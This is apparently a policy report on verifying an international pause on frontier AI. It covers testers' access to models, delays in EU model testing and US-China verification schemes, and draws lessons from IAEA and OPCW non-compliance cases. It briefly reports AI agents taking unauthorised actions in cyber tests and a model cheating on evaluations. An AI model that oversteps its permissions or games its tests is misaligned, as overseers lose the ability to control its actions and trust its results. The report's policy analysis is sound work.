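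### Withholding what testers need

Better tests need more access, and the state concerned controls most of it. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send the model questions and read its responses. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may allow fine-tuning. White-box access covers everything, including the internal signals that developers use in training. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access where a decision about deployment depends on the result, and an order to halt development would be a more serious decision.

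A government can refuse each item on grounds that sound reasonable and sometimes are.

| What testers need | What they use it for | Ground for refusing | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, or deep access to them | Fine-tuning and a look at the model's internal workings | Theft of the company's most valuable asset | Testing through a controlled connection or on the company's premises |
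| Checkpoints | Showing when an ability appeared | They reveal training methods and unreleased products | A few sealed copies, chosen by the testers |
| Logs | Computation used, incidents, conduct of the model in use | Customers' data and military or intelligence users | Redacted logs with proof that nobody altered them |
| Computing power | Enough runs for a clear result | The chips are busy, or foreigners may not direct work on them | A reserved share, agreed in advance |
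| Staff interviews | Checking the documents against what people did | Confidentiality contracts and classified work | Interviews with a government lawyer present |

Companies have real secrets to protect, and even partial access reveals some of them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that testers can work out a model's size and some of its architecture from word probabilities alone. They propose safeguards from other industries, including temporary accounts that expire, records of every file opened, and escorts on site. These may be adequate when the tester is a private firm that wants to stay in business, but they are weaker protection against an inspector whose government wants the model. Scher and colleagues list the leaking of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own draft.

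National security claims are harder to dispute, because outsiders cannot check them without seeing what the state says it must hide. The problem is worst where forbidden and permitted work go on in the same building. War on the Rocks gives the example of biotechnology, where a fermenter may hold beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the rest of the plant may contain valuable processes unrelated to weapons. Data centres pose the same difficulty, because the same chips can train a banned model at night and serve hospitals and a defence ministry during the day.

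A government could also refuse on safety grounds. Assessors learn most about a model's dangerous abilities by switching off its safeguards and letting it act. According to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026), AISI reported in August 2026 that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models had taken 19 unauthorised actions during controlled cyber tests, none of which caused any known harm. A state could still plausibly say that it will not allow foreign testers to run such tests on its territory until they show that their test environment can contain the model.

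Staff interviews are useful only if employees dare to speak. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors working alongside employees and questioning them, as they do at banks and nuclear plants. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, includes whistleblowers, who would need protection from their own governments, among six layers of verification. A state can grant every interview the assessor requests and still learn from people in the room which engineers said what.

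A government can sometimes avoid refusing outright by saying that it lacks the power or the information. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a November 2026 opinion article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, describes how this could happen in both the United States and China. No American federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for AISI. In China, many of the best-qualified experts work at private institutes that cannot compel companies to open their most advanced models or internal logs.

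The excuse is less convincing from China. It has the world's most extensive AI regulations, with mandatory registration and testing of models, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Delo notes that Chinese regulators have already sent representatives into AI laboratories to discuss limits on releasing the most advanced models. If Chinese testers lack access, it is because the government has not arranged it. The United States could also legislate, but incident-reporting bills have stalled in Congress.

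### Three months to open one model

The European Union's attempt to test Anthropic's Mythos shows that access can be slow even when nobody is threatening a halt. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined during the talks to meet members of the European Parliament and officials of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due in San Francisco on 28 May 2026 to ask for the model. By 1 June the company had agreed to give ENISA access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

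Testing did not start until about three months after that, and ENISA did not have the newest version, 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. Neither the company nor the Commission has said which configuration the agency is testing, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. An assessor that did not know which configuration it had tested could not defend its result if a state with that information disputed it.

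Nobody has shown that Anthropic deliberately delayed. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reported that the talks after the offer were about guaranteeing "secure access" on the European side, so ENISA's own preparations may account for some of the time. The delay is still a rough lower bound for a contested case, because here the developer had agreed, its home government was not defending it against a finding, and the agency had no power to stop anything. The think tank CEPS (2026) took the shutdown of another Anthropic model, Fable 5, as proof that the United States could end European access overnight.

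A party that gives testers access may also gain control over their report. OpenAI gave METR the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning. In exchange, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. It warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. A state whose developers are being tested could ask for the same right on grounds of secrecy, which would give it something close to a veto over the technical report.

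### What Washington and Beijing might accept

Twelve researchers from China, the United States and Europe address the question of access in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit behind the International Dialogues on AI Safety, published the paper on 24 November 2026. The paper starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that somebody can check, such as "this sealed model succeeded in fewer than five of a hundred attempts" rather than "our AI is under control". It then discusses three complementary approaches, which it calls oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

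Other writers have described methods that seem to fit each approach. Inspectors and outside auditors would provide oversight. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers write in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that developers' own reports do not replace external checks. For proof, Lawfare explains how one side can run an agreed program on its private data and convince the other that it used the right program and data, while revealing only the result. For infrastructure, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a data centre that both sides have checked, where such private computations could run.

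These methods fit what Chinese scholars say they want. Dong, who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing, objects that American institutions judge American firms' models by standards they wrote themselves, and that terms such as "frontier threshold" have become tools of industrial policy. She wants scientists from several countries to agree on which abilities to test, and third parties to run replicable tests without seeing weights or trade secrets. In the United States, the Carnegie Endowment argues that both countries would gain from sharing test methods, since the next advance in safety testing might well come from China. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the technology company Amodo, also proposes checking a narrow set of claims while keeping weights, training data and test questions hidden.

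A proof of this kind would remove the excuse that testing exposes secrets, but it would not settle the scientific disputes. It could show that the agreed program ran on the agreed model, but not that the test was a good one. It would have certified results of 11.3, 71 and 270 hours equally well. It also could not show that the state had handed over its most capable model. Dong expects red lines and the origin of test data to remain contentious.

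The tools are also unfinished. Shih and colleagues say that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research and testing with the authorities and companies concerned. Baker reaches a similar judgment about verifying rules on large-scale AI development. For the next few years, the two governments seem most likely to accept an exchange of test methods, which Bessent has said he expects, and perhaps a shared set of tests that each side runs at home. They seem far less likely to give foreign testers deep access to a leading American or Chinese model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks even an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

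### Telling a reasonable request from obstruction

Because good and bad objections often use the same words, the assessor has to look at what else the state does. A useful objection names a fault and predicts its effect. For example, a state might say that eight of the tasks have leaked and that its model falls below the threshold without them, which a second team could check within days. The objection that the science of evaluation is immature is less useful, because it applies to every test and will still apply next year.

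A government's objections are hard to believe if it accepted the questions, the pass mark and the number of runs in advance and found fault with them only after a bad result. The exception is a fault that nobody could have foreseen, such as how much GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In that case, a fair-minded state would ask the assessor to apply the same correction to other countries' models, including any whose scores would rise.

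The clearest sign of good faith is whether the state supplies what its own complaint calls for. A state that says ten runs are too few should offer the chips for a hundred, and one that says the testers misunderstood the model should give them longer access. Charnock and colleagues point out that more access and time reduce false alarms as well as missed dangers, because testers can repeat failed tests and understand the context better. External testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the EU's code of practice treats twenty working days as appropriate for most evaluations. A state that allowed its assessor one week and then called the report superficial would be objecting to the effects of a limit it had set.

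Refusing a test does not prove that a state's developers crossed the threshold. The state may have military users on the same servers, or may fear that a rival's inspectors will steal its technology. Governments have refused nuclear inspectors for similar reasons. A state with these concerns can still offer an alternative, such as a test on its own premises by a team from a third country. If it also rejects every alternative, the assessor cannot run a test.

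Willingness to stop the disputed training during the re-test would be stronger evidence, because a pause sets back the state's own developers. A government that offers to pause gains nothing from a slow re-test and has a reason to help the testers finish. If training continues, the state gains from each week of argument whether or not its objection is sound. Expecting a pause is harsh on an innocent state, which would have to idle its developers because of a result that may be wrong 31% of the time, as in the example above. It is easier to justify when the re-test lasts four weeks than when nobody knows how long it will last.

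## How long did nuclear findings take when the state concerned resisted?

The IAEA's nuclear inspectors have met most of the tactics described above, from postponed visits to disputed samples. The agency's rules give no government a veto over a finding, but findings against states that resisted still took between ten months and about six years from the first evidence. In the latest case, the agency's governing Board waited another fifteen months before taking its finding to the UN Security Council.

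### A procedure without a deadline

Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, written in the 1950s, covers the whole process in part of one paragraph. Inspectors must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. If the Board finds that non-compliance has occurred, it must call on the state to remedy it "forthwith" and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, notes that the Statute sets no time limit for telling the Council. He headed the agency's safeguards department, which runs the inspections, during most of the first Iran case.

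The Statute does not define non-compliance either. The agency's glossary, which has no legal force, describes it as a violation of a safeguards agreement, the treaty under which a state accepts inspections. This is little help to the Board in deciding whether a late form or an undeclared laboratory counts as non-compliance.

The safeguards agreements loosen the procedure further, mostly using "may" where the Statute uses "shall". If the agency cannot verify that a state has kept its nuclear material out of weapons, the Board may report this to the Council, but must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. In 2003 the IAEA's lawyers advised that the Director General could choose whether and when to report a breach, and did not have to call it non-compliance.

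A case also goes through several stages before it reaches the Board. An inspector who notices a discrepancy usually raises it with the plant's operator, and if that doesn't resolve it, headquarters writes to the government. The head of safeguards then decides whether to tell the Director General, who may prefer to raise it privately with the state's ambassador. This is a sensible way to handle clerical errors, but it allows a state with something to hide several rounds of correspondence before any formal accusation. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, studied the eight cases that the agency had brought to its Board since 1991 and found that none had followed the simple procedure in the Statute.

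### Iran, 2002 to 2006

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building undeclared nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General of the IAEA, raised this with Iran's nuclear chief in September, and Iran agreed to an October inspection visit. The visit did not take place until late February 2003, after what ElBaradei later called "a long list of excuses".

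Iran then admitted that Natanz was a uranium enrichment plant, but denied that it had been required to declare the plant. Under the old rule in its safeguards arrangements, Iran had to give notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. All other states with such arrangements had accepted a newer rule that required notice at the planning stage. Iran accepted the newer rule later in 2003.

ElBaradei's first written report reached the Board in June 2003. The United States wanted an immediate finding, but he replied that verification was still "work in progress". His much longer report of 10 November included a fourteen-page technical chronology. He concluded that Iran had concealed many nuclear activities and had breached its agreement.

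By then Iran had made a deal with France, Germany and Britain, whose foreign ministers had gone to Tehran in October. Iran had offered to suspend enrichment and sign an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, and the three countries had indicated that they would not seek a referral if Iran kept these promises. Iran confirmed both promises to the IAEA on 10 November, the day ElBaradei issued his report. The Board noted the "breaches" and made no finding.

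During 2004 Iran answered some questions and left others open. It resumed making and testing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, after the Board criticised it in June. In November it signed a second deal with the Europeans, the Paris Agreement, one day before the IAEA secretariat circulated its next report. It again suspended enrichment, on condition that the Europeans not support a referral. In the first half of 2005 ElBaradei gave the Board no written report on Iran, apparently with European support.

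The Paris Agreement collapsed after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005 and his government resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment. On 24 September the IAEA Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. It set no date for reporting Iran to the Security Council, and in November it postponed the report while Russia offered to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. Iran rejected the offer and in January 2006 began removing IAEA seals from its equipment.

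The IAEA Board voted 27 to 3 in early February 2006 to refer Iran to the UN Security Council. In July the Council gave Iran a month to suspend enrichment. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December, fifty-two months after the August 2002 press conference in Washington that revealed Iran's undeclared nuclear sites.

The finding against Iran took thirty-seven months. About fifteen of them, including the half-year wait for the first visit, passed before the secretariat set out the breaches in its November 2003 report. Iran caused part of the remaining twenty-two-month delay with well-timed concessions, but the governments on the Board chose to wait.

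### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

North Korea's case can look much faster. Hans Blix, ElBaradei's predecessor, asked on 11 February 1993 for a special inspection, which goes beyond routine inspections and can include places the state has not declared. The Board made its finding seven weeks later, on 1 April.

The dispute had started with the first inspections, in May and June 1992. The IAEA analysed North Korea's declared plutonium and concluded that it must have come from fuel irradiated at a different time than declared. This suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. In September, North Korea kept some inspectors out of buildings at its Yongbyon nuclear complex. In December, Blix asked for "visits" to two suspected waste sites, hoping the milder word would make it easier for North Korea to agree. The finding came ten months after the first inspections.

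The process moved quickly in the last seven weeks because North Korea stopped giving partial answers. It refused the special inspection, and on 22 February the Board saw American satellite images of a trench running from the plutonium laboratory to an underground waste tank. This was the first time a government had shared intelligence with the Board. The Board unanimously told North Korea to give access. On 12 March North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Board then adopted its finding by 28 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

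The Security Council issued a statement on 8 April and a resolution on 11 May that, because of Chinese opposition, merely "called upon" North Korea to comply. In June 1994 North Korea unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that hindered the inspectors, the Board suspended most technical aid to the country, and North Korea left the agency. An agreement with the United States later that year froze its declared programme for a time. The Council imposed no sanctions until October 2006, after North Korea's first nuclear test.

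North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and had eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but did not do so until April 1992. The treaty has no procedure for a member that fails to comply, so inspectors could not start looking for plutonium until almost five years after the deadline.

### Syria, 2007 to 2011

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Israel had alerted the United States in 2006, and by 2007 American officials had concluded that the building was a nuclear reactor. They did not tell the IAEA until April 2008, seven months after the attack, so the first delay came from governments that believed Syria had built a reactor.

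By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had levelled the site and put up a new building. It let them go anywhere on the site but claimed that the destroyed building had belonged to a missile factory. It supplied no supporting documents and would not show them the debris. In July it postponed a second visit. After laboratories found particles of processed uranium in the samples, Syria blamed them on Israeli bombs. Israel declined to give the agency its evidence.

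Inspectors then found similar particles at a small declared research reactor in Damascus. Syria cooperated more on this lesser problem, but slowly. It refused one inspection partly because, it said, its experts had to support its delegation at an IAEA Board meeting. In September 2010 it agreed to a plan of action, and in April 2011 it let inspectors visit a related plant at Homs. The agency then handled these questions as part of its routine work. Syria never allowed a second visit to Dair Alzour.

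Goldschmidt argued that in November 2008 the Board should have given Syria thirty days to open the locations, and then had the Director General make a special inspection. Syria would have had to either give access or plainly refuse it two and a half years before the finding. Olli Heinonen, Goldschmidt's successor as head of safeguards, also favoured a special inspection, but ElBaradei thought there was no obvious legal basis for one. In a leaked cable, American diplomats reported that a British adviser had warned the next Director General, Yukiya Amano, against taking on "too many dragons at once" while the Iranian case was still unresolved.

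In May 2011 Amano concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. On 9 June the Board accepted this, found Syria in non-compliance and referred the case to the Security Council, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. Russia argued that a reactor that no longer existed could not threaten international peace. The Council had still not acted when Findlay wrote in 2015.

### Iran again, 2019 to 2026

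The second Iranian case began in 2019, when IAEA inspectors found traces of processed uranium at a site Iran had not declared. The agency asked to see two more sites in early 2020, and Iran kept inspectors out for about seven months. It let them in that autumn but did not satisfactorily explain the uranium.

In June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), quotes the resolution, in which the Board criticised Iran for "sanitizing locations" and for repeatedly failing to explain the uranium particles credibly. FDD is a Washington institute that favours strong pressure on Iran, but its account relies on the Board's own words.

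Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites just after the vote. Iran then restricted access to most of its 22 nuclear sites, arguing that the damaged ones were unsafe, that hostilities were continuing, and that it had no agreement with Washington on inspectors' return. The IAEA rejected these arguments as legally invalid, though the danger at a bombed plant may be real. In September 2026 its Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that the agency had lost track of the enriched uranium at the attacked sites more than a year earlier. The attacks gave Iran a new reason to refuse inspections and made the missing material harder to trace.

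Later that week the Board voted for referral by 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions. China and Russia voted against, and FDD does not expect either to support new penalties in the Council. UN sanctions had already returned in September 2025 through the 2015 nuclear deal's snapback procedure, which did not require a Board referral.

### What made the cases slow

For comparison, the table includes Libya, which announced in December 2003 that it would give up its secret weapons programmes and then cooperated with inspectors.

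| Case | First evidence | Finding | Months to finding | Months from finding to referral | Months from finding to UN sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | June 1992 | April 1993 | 10 | Under 1 | 162, after a nuclear test |
| Iran, first case | August 2002 | September 2005 | 37 | 4 | 15 |
| Syria | September 2007 | June 2011 | 45 | Under 1 | None by 2015 |
| Iran, second case | 2019 | June 2025 | 65 to 77 | 15 | 3, through snapback |
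| Libya, which cooperated | December 2003 | March 2004 | Under 3 | Under 1, for information only | None sought |

The first column involves some judgement. Governments had been telling the IAEA about possible secret work in Iran since the early 1990s, and counting from then would make the first case far longer. If Syria's case starts when the agency received the American evidence, it took 38 months instead of 45. The order of the cases stays the same under either count, and the finding on the cooperating state came much faster than the others.

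Among the states that resisted, open refusal led to the quickest finding. Iran and Syria delayed findings for longer by cooperating in part. In Findlay's account, Iran seemed by late 2004 to be gaming the system to avoid a referral. A partial answer gives friendly governments a reason to ask for more time, and inspectors have to check it whether or not it is honest. Some of the extra time was useful, because the wider access that Iran granted from late 2003 revealed new information, which raised new questions.

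In early 2010 Syria flatly refused an inspection at its declared research reactor. Heinonen saw the refusal as useful to the agency and told American diplomats that Syria had handed it "a golden ticket". The agency's legal adviser would say only that such a refusal was inconsistent with Syria's obligations, then stressed that the two sides were discussing a new date.

The Board's calendar also helped a state that answered late. The Board normally takes up a long-running case at its regular meetings, about four times a year, so a promise made just before a meeting can gain a government roughly three months. Iran made promises just before meetings in November 2003 and November 2004. After the damning report of 10 November 2003, the Board held seven regular meetings before the one at which it made the finding.

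Negotiations outside the IAEA caused much of the remaining delay. In both deals the Europeans offered to hold off on referral, so a finding would have endangered the suspension they had just obtained. Something similar happened ten years later. *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* (Findlay, 2016) describes how the Board ended its inquiry into Iran's alleged past weapons work in December 2015, after the nuclear deal. The secretariat had reported that Iran had not cooperated enough to settle some of its concerns.

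The Board was also increasingly divided. Votes for a finding fell from 28 against North Korea to 22 against Iran and 17 against Syria. Findlay gives the split between Western and non-aligned governments as the main reason, but he also mentions harder technical evidence and closer ties between accused states. The division did not block any of the findings, because a simple majority is enough. It did slow them, because governors prefer to decide by consensus and tend to ask for another report when they don't have it. The absence of a veto therefore saved less time than the rules would suggest.

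The Director General also had reasons to go slowly. Once a case reaches the Security Council, the secretariat has to do more inspections and write more reports, often without extra money. It also risks its reputation if it alleges non-compliance and the Board disagrees. In 2003, the Bush administration wanted ElBaradei to use the word "non-compliance" so that it could argue that the Statute required an immediate referral. He feared that Iran would respond by leaving the treaty, as North Korea had, so he used "breach" instead.

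### Was the wait over Iran a failure?

In 2009 the International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, a panel sponsored by Australia and Japan, said that fear of the consequences had delayed the finding on Iran by three years and put the IAEA's credibility at risk. It wanted the agency to apply technical criteria and leave the politics to the Security Council. It also thought the agency's Board had demanded too much proof, since the safeguards agreements allow a finding if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted.

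The main reply is the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible* (2010), by Peter Jenkins, who represented Britain on the Board during the first Iran case. He counts less than two years, starting from the Board meeting of November 2003. The commission's figure is about right if the count starts with the disclosures of 2002. The starting date matters because Jenkins leaves out the time Iran took to answer the inspectors, while the commission attributes all of the delay to the IAEA's handling of the finding.

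Goldschmidt's criticism is mainly legal. He argues that a state that conceals nuclear material for years is in non-compliance whatever word the Director General uses, and that the Board's uneven decisions gave Iran arguments for its defence. Iranian officials later exploited ElBaradei's careful wording by claiming that the referral had no legal basis because inspectors had never reported any "non-compliance". Iran could also point out that the Board had made no finding against South Korea or Egypt, although both had failed to declare sensitive nuclear work.

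To prevent this, Goldschmidt wants the Board to treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the report rules that out. He also notes that a finding need not lead to punishment. The Board reported Libya to the Council "for information purposes only" and praised its cooperation, and the United States soon lifted sanctions.

Jenkins answers that the Board has a political job, which he reads the Statute as defining as judging whether a breach matters for international peace. He says almost all members were content in 2003 to give the European deal a chance. He thinks a strict definition of non-compliance could make things worse, because a majority could use it to ignore a dangerous breach that the drafters had not foreseen. He also doubts that a technical official would be faster. If the decision had belonged to ElBaradei, who openly opposed a finding in September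 2005, Iran would probably have escaped one.

This last point is strong evidence against the commission's remedy, because taking the decision away from governments would have given it to the person most reluctant to make it. Events since 2010 have weakened another part of Jenkins's case. He could write then that every referral except Iran's had followed the finding within days, but Iran's second referral took fifteen months.

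The benefits of waiting are harder to judge. For parts of 2003 to 2005, Iran suspended work that worried inspectors and gave them access they could not have demanded, including a restricted visit to the Parchin military base. But it ended one suspension in 2004 and the other in 2005. It also ignored the Council's demands after the referral, so an earlier finding might not have stopped it either. North Korea faced a quick finding and still built a bomb. Neither Jenkins nor Goldschmidt can show what Iran would have done if the Board had acted in November 2003. Both were also defending their own records, as Jenkins had helped to make the decisions and Goldschmidt had run the department whose evidence the Board set aside. Findlay's account of this period relies heavily on a later study that Goldschmidt co-wrote.

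In November 2003 the Board could have met both objections by making the finding at once and leaving the date of referral open, as it did in September 2005. This would have put the breach on record while the Europeans went on negotiating. But this was a few months after the invasion of Iraq, and many governments delayed the finding because they believed it would lead automatically to the Security Council, and perhaps to war. A halt treaty could have a worse version of this problem if a finding immediately obliged the state concerned to stop its developers, because council members who wanted more time to negotiate would then have to withhold the finding.

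### Few cases, and none against a great power

These figures come from four episodes involving three states. Iraq also resisted inspectors for years, but its case is not comparable because the agency discovered its weapons programme after Iraq had lost a war, and inspectors there had special powers from the Security Council. Four cases are too few for an average to mean much, and the two Iranian ones are not independent of each other.

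The sample also includes only disputes that became crises. The IAEA settles most problems privately and does not publish its annual report on how states carry out their safeguards agreements. A dispute over one reactor in India and another in Pakistan ended more quietly. The Director General told the Board in September 1981 that he could no longer verify that fuel was staying in peaceful use, and by June 1982 both governments had agreed to more safeguards. Those nine months were shorter than the time it took to reach a finding on any of the resisting states. If cases like this are common, the table exaggerates the usual delay.

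Other missing cases would raise the figures. Heinonen says the agency had suspicions about South Korea at least ten years before it acted on them, although other former officials dispute this. A state that stalls well enough may never face a finding, in which case its delay would not appear in any list of findings.

None of the eight cases that the IAEA secretariat had brought to the Board by 2015, nor the second Iranian case, concerned a permanent member of the Security Council. IAEA safeguards are voluntary for those members. North Korea, Iran and Syria had to seek support from other states on the Board and hope that Russia or China would protect them in the Council. The United States or China would have its own vote on the Board and veto in the Council, and nobody has measured how long a finding against such a state would take.

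## What happened when a state or its ally could veto the inquiry?

No single government can block a finding by the IAEA's Board, but any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto one there. In 2017 Russia used its veto to end an investigation into chemical attacks in Syria, and in 2024 it used it to end a panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea. Both times, other governments formed a replacement. The replacement for the Syria investigation issued its first report 29 months after the original body closed, and the replacement for the North Korea panel issued its first after 13 months.

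A veto can stop an inquiry from starting, end it midway, prevent a finding that a state broke its obligations, or prevent a penalty. A veto that does one of these does not necessarily do the others. Russia's veto ended the Syrian investigation, for example, but came too late to prevent a finding against the Syrian government.

### Chemical attacks in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its fact-finding team in Syria could establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but had no mandate to name the culprit. In August 2015 the UN Security Council created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to do that. Russia could have vetoed the new body, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Vetoes End Syria CW Probe* reports that Russia and the United States both supported it.

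The mechanism needed regular renewal, which made it fragile even without a veto. Uruguay's delegate later recalled that when the Council renewed it late in 2016, many experienced staff left and it could not operate for six months. It still blamed the Syrian armed forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015. All three used chlorine, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution that would have imposed sanctions over those findings.

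On 4 April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed nearly 100 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The Joint Investigative Mechanism investigated under a mandate that ran until 17 November. On 24 October, two days before its report was due, the United States asked the Security Council to extend the mandate by a year. According to the United Nations' summary of the debate, *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*, Russia first moved to postpone the vote until 7 November and lost, with four members in favour, eight against and three abstaining. It then vetoed the extension, which had eleven votes in favour.

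The Russian ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the Council should read the report before deciding whether to renew the investigators' mandate, and he promised to accept clear evidence of guilt. The American delegate replied that Syria's allies were attacking the investigators to hide the truth. The British delegate objected to making the mandate depend on the report's conclusions.

The report came out on 26 October, less than seven months after the attack and faster than any of the nuclear findings against states that resisted. Human Rights Watch's *Syria Chemical Findings Demand Accountability* (2017) quotes the report's conclusion that the mechanism was "confident" of Syria's responsibility for the sarin. The October veto could not prevent the report because the mandate still had three weeks to run.

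Russia rejected the conclusion. On 16 November it vetoed a second American draft, while a rival text that Russia had written and Bolivia had then taken over won only four votes. The next day Japan proposed extending the mandate by thirty days. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017), the Secretary-General would have had twenty days to suggest changes to the mechanism's structure and methods. Twelve members voted in favour, but Russia cast its third veto in twenty-four days, and the mandate expired at midnight.

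Nebenzia said that he could accept an extension only if it corrected fundamental flaws, and that the Council should not rubber-stamp baseless accusations. Egypt, which had voted for renewal in October, shared some of his concerns about methods and also wanted the investigators to visit sites in Syria and gather evidence sooner. But Japan's draft would have started work on the methods without closing the inquiry, and Russia refused it. That is the best evidence that better methods were not Russia's main concern. By the Swedish delegate's count, some sixty allegations of chemical weapons use in Syria were still open when the mechanism closed.

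### The OPCW takes over

Russian vetoes blocked several attempts in the Council to restart an inquiry, according to the Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame* (2018). Attacks continued in the meantime, including one in Douma in April 2018 that killed dozens.

Eleven governments, including Britain and the United States, then took the question to a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where every member of the Convention has one vote and none has a veto. A decision needs a yes from two-thirds of the members voting yes or no. The vote on 27 June 2018 was 82 to 24, with 26 abstentions, according to McLeish's chapter *Chemical weapons* in SIPRI's yearbook.

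OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) instructed OPCW staff to identify who had carried out attacks in Syria on which the mechanism had not reported. In it, the members also condemned the attacks that the mechanism had blamed on Syria, and noted that Syria must therefore have failed to declare and destroy all its chemical weapons. This amounted to a political finding against Syria, eight months after the report on Khan Shaykhun.

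Russia called the decision unlawful. In *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018), its Foreign Ministry argued that only the Security Council may coerce states, that attributing blame is part of coercion, and that the OPCW could gain this power only if the Convention were amended. Supporters replied that the Convention already covered attribution, citing, among other provisions, a paragraph of its annex that requires inspectors to report information that could identify the origin of a chemical weapon. Russia's reading would have given it a veto again, because it holds one in the Council and any single member can block an amendment to the Convention by voting against it.

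The opponents next turned to the budget. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 27 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a budget that included money for the new work. The budget failed by one vote because approval requires two-thirds of all 41 members, so an abstention has the same effect as a no. The Conference, which does not count abstentions, passed the budget in November by 99 to 27. McLeish also describes a Russian operation against the OPCW itself. According to the Dutch defence minister, Russian military intelligence officers prepared in April 2018 to hack the organisation's network from near its headquarters, and Dutch agents sent them home.

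The new Investigation and Identification Team started work in June 2019. Its first report (OPCW, 2020) came out on 8 April 2020, three years after the attacks it covered. It blamed the Syrian air force for dropping sarin and chlorine on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. *Watchdog blames Syria*, in the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, reported that Damascus had repeatedly refused to cooperate. Syria's ambassador dismissed the conclusions as based on fabricated information (Sabbagh, 2020, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Bassam Sabbagh*).

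In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021 the Conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights*. The vote came four years after the Khan Shaykhun attack and was the first time the OPCW had imposed this penalty on a member.

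The workaround restored the power to name the culprit, but the OPCW could do little to punish it. Syria Direct notes that the OPCW cannot expel a member. It can recommend that governments take collective measures, or refer the case to the Security Council, where Russia and China were likely to veto any penalty. The UN Secretary-General passed the team's report to the Council in 2020, but the Council imposed no penalty.

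The loss of voting rights does not seem to have changed the Assad government's behaviour. Syria declared 26 chemical weapons sites in 2013, and the OPCW suspects there were about 100 more. Inspectors gained access to undeclared sites only after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had been found (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*, 2026). The Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus on 9 July 2026 (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*, 2026). The Conference had already given the Council discretion to do this before Syria met every condition, and had stated that the case set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*, 2025).

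### The panel on North Korea

In 2009 the Security Council set up a panel of eight experts to report on whether states were obeying its sanctions on North Korea. The Council had to renew the panel's mandate every year, and did so until 2024. Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024) reports that members postponed that year's vote by six days to keep negotiating but did not agree on a new text. On 28 March thirteen members voted to renew the mandate, China abstained and Russia vetoed. The mandate ended a month later.

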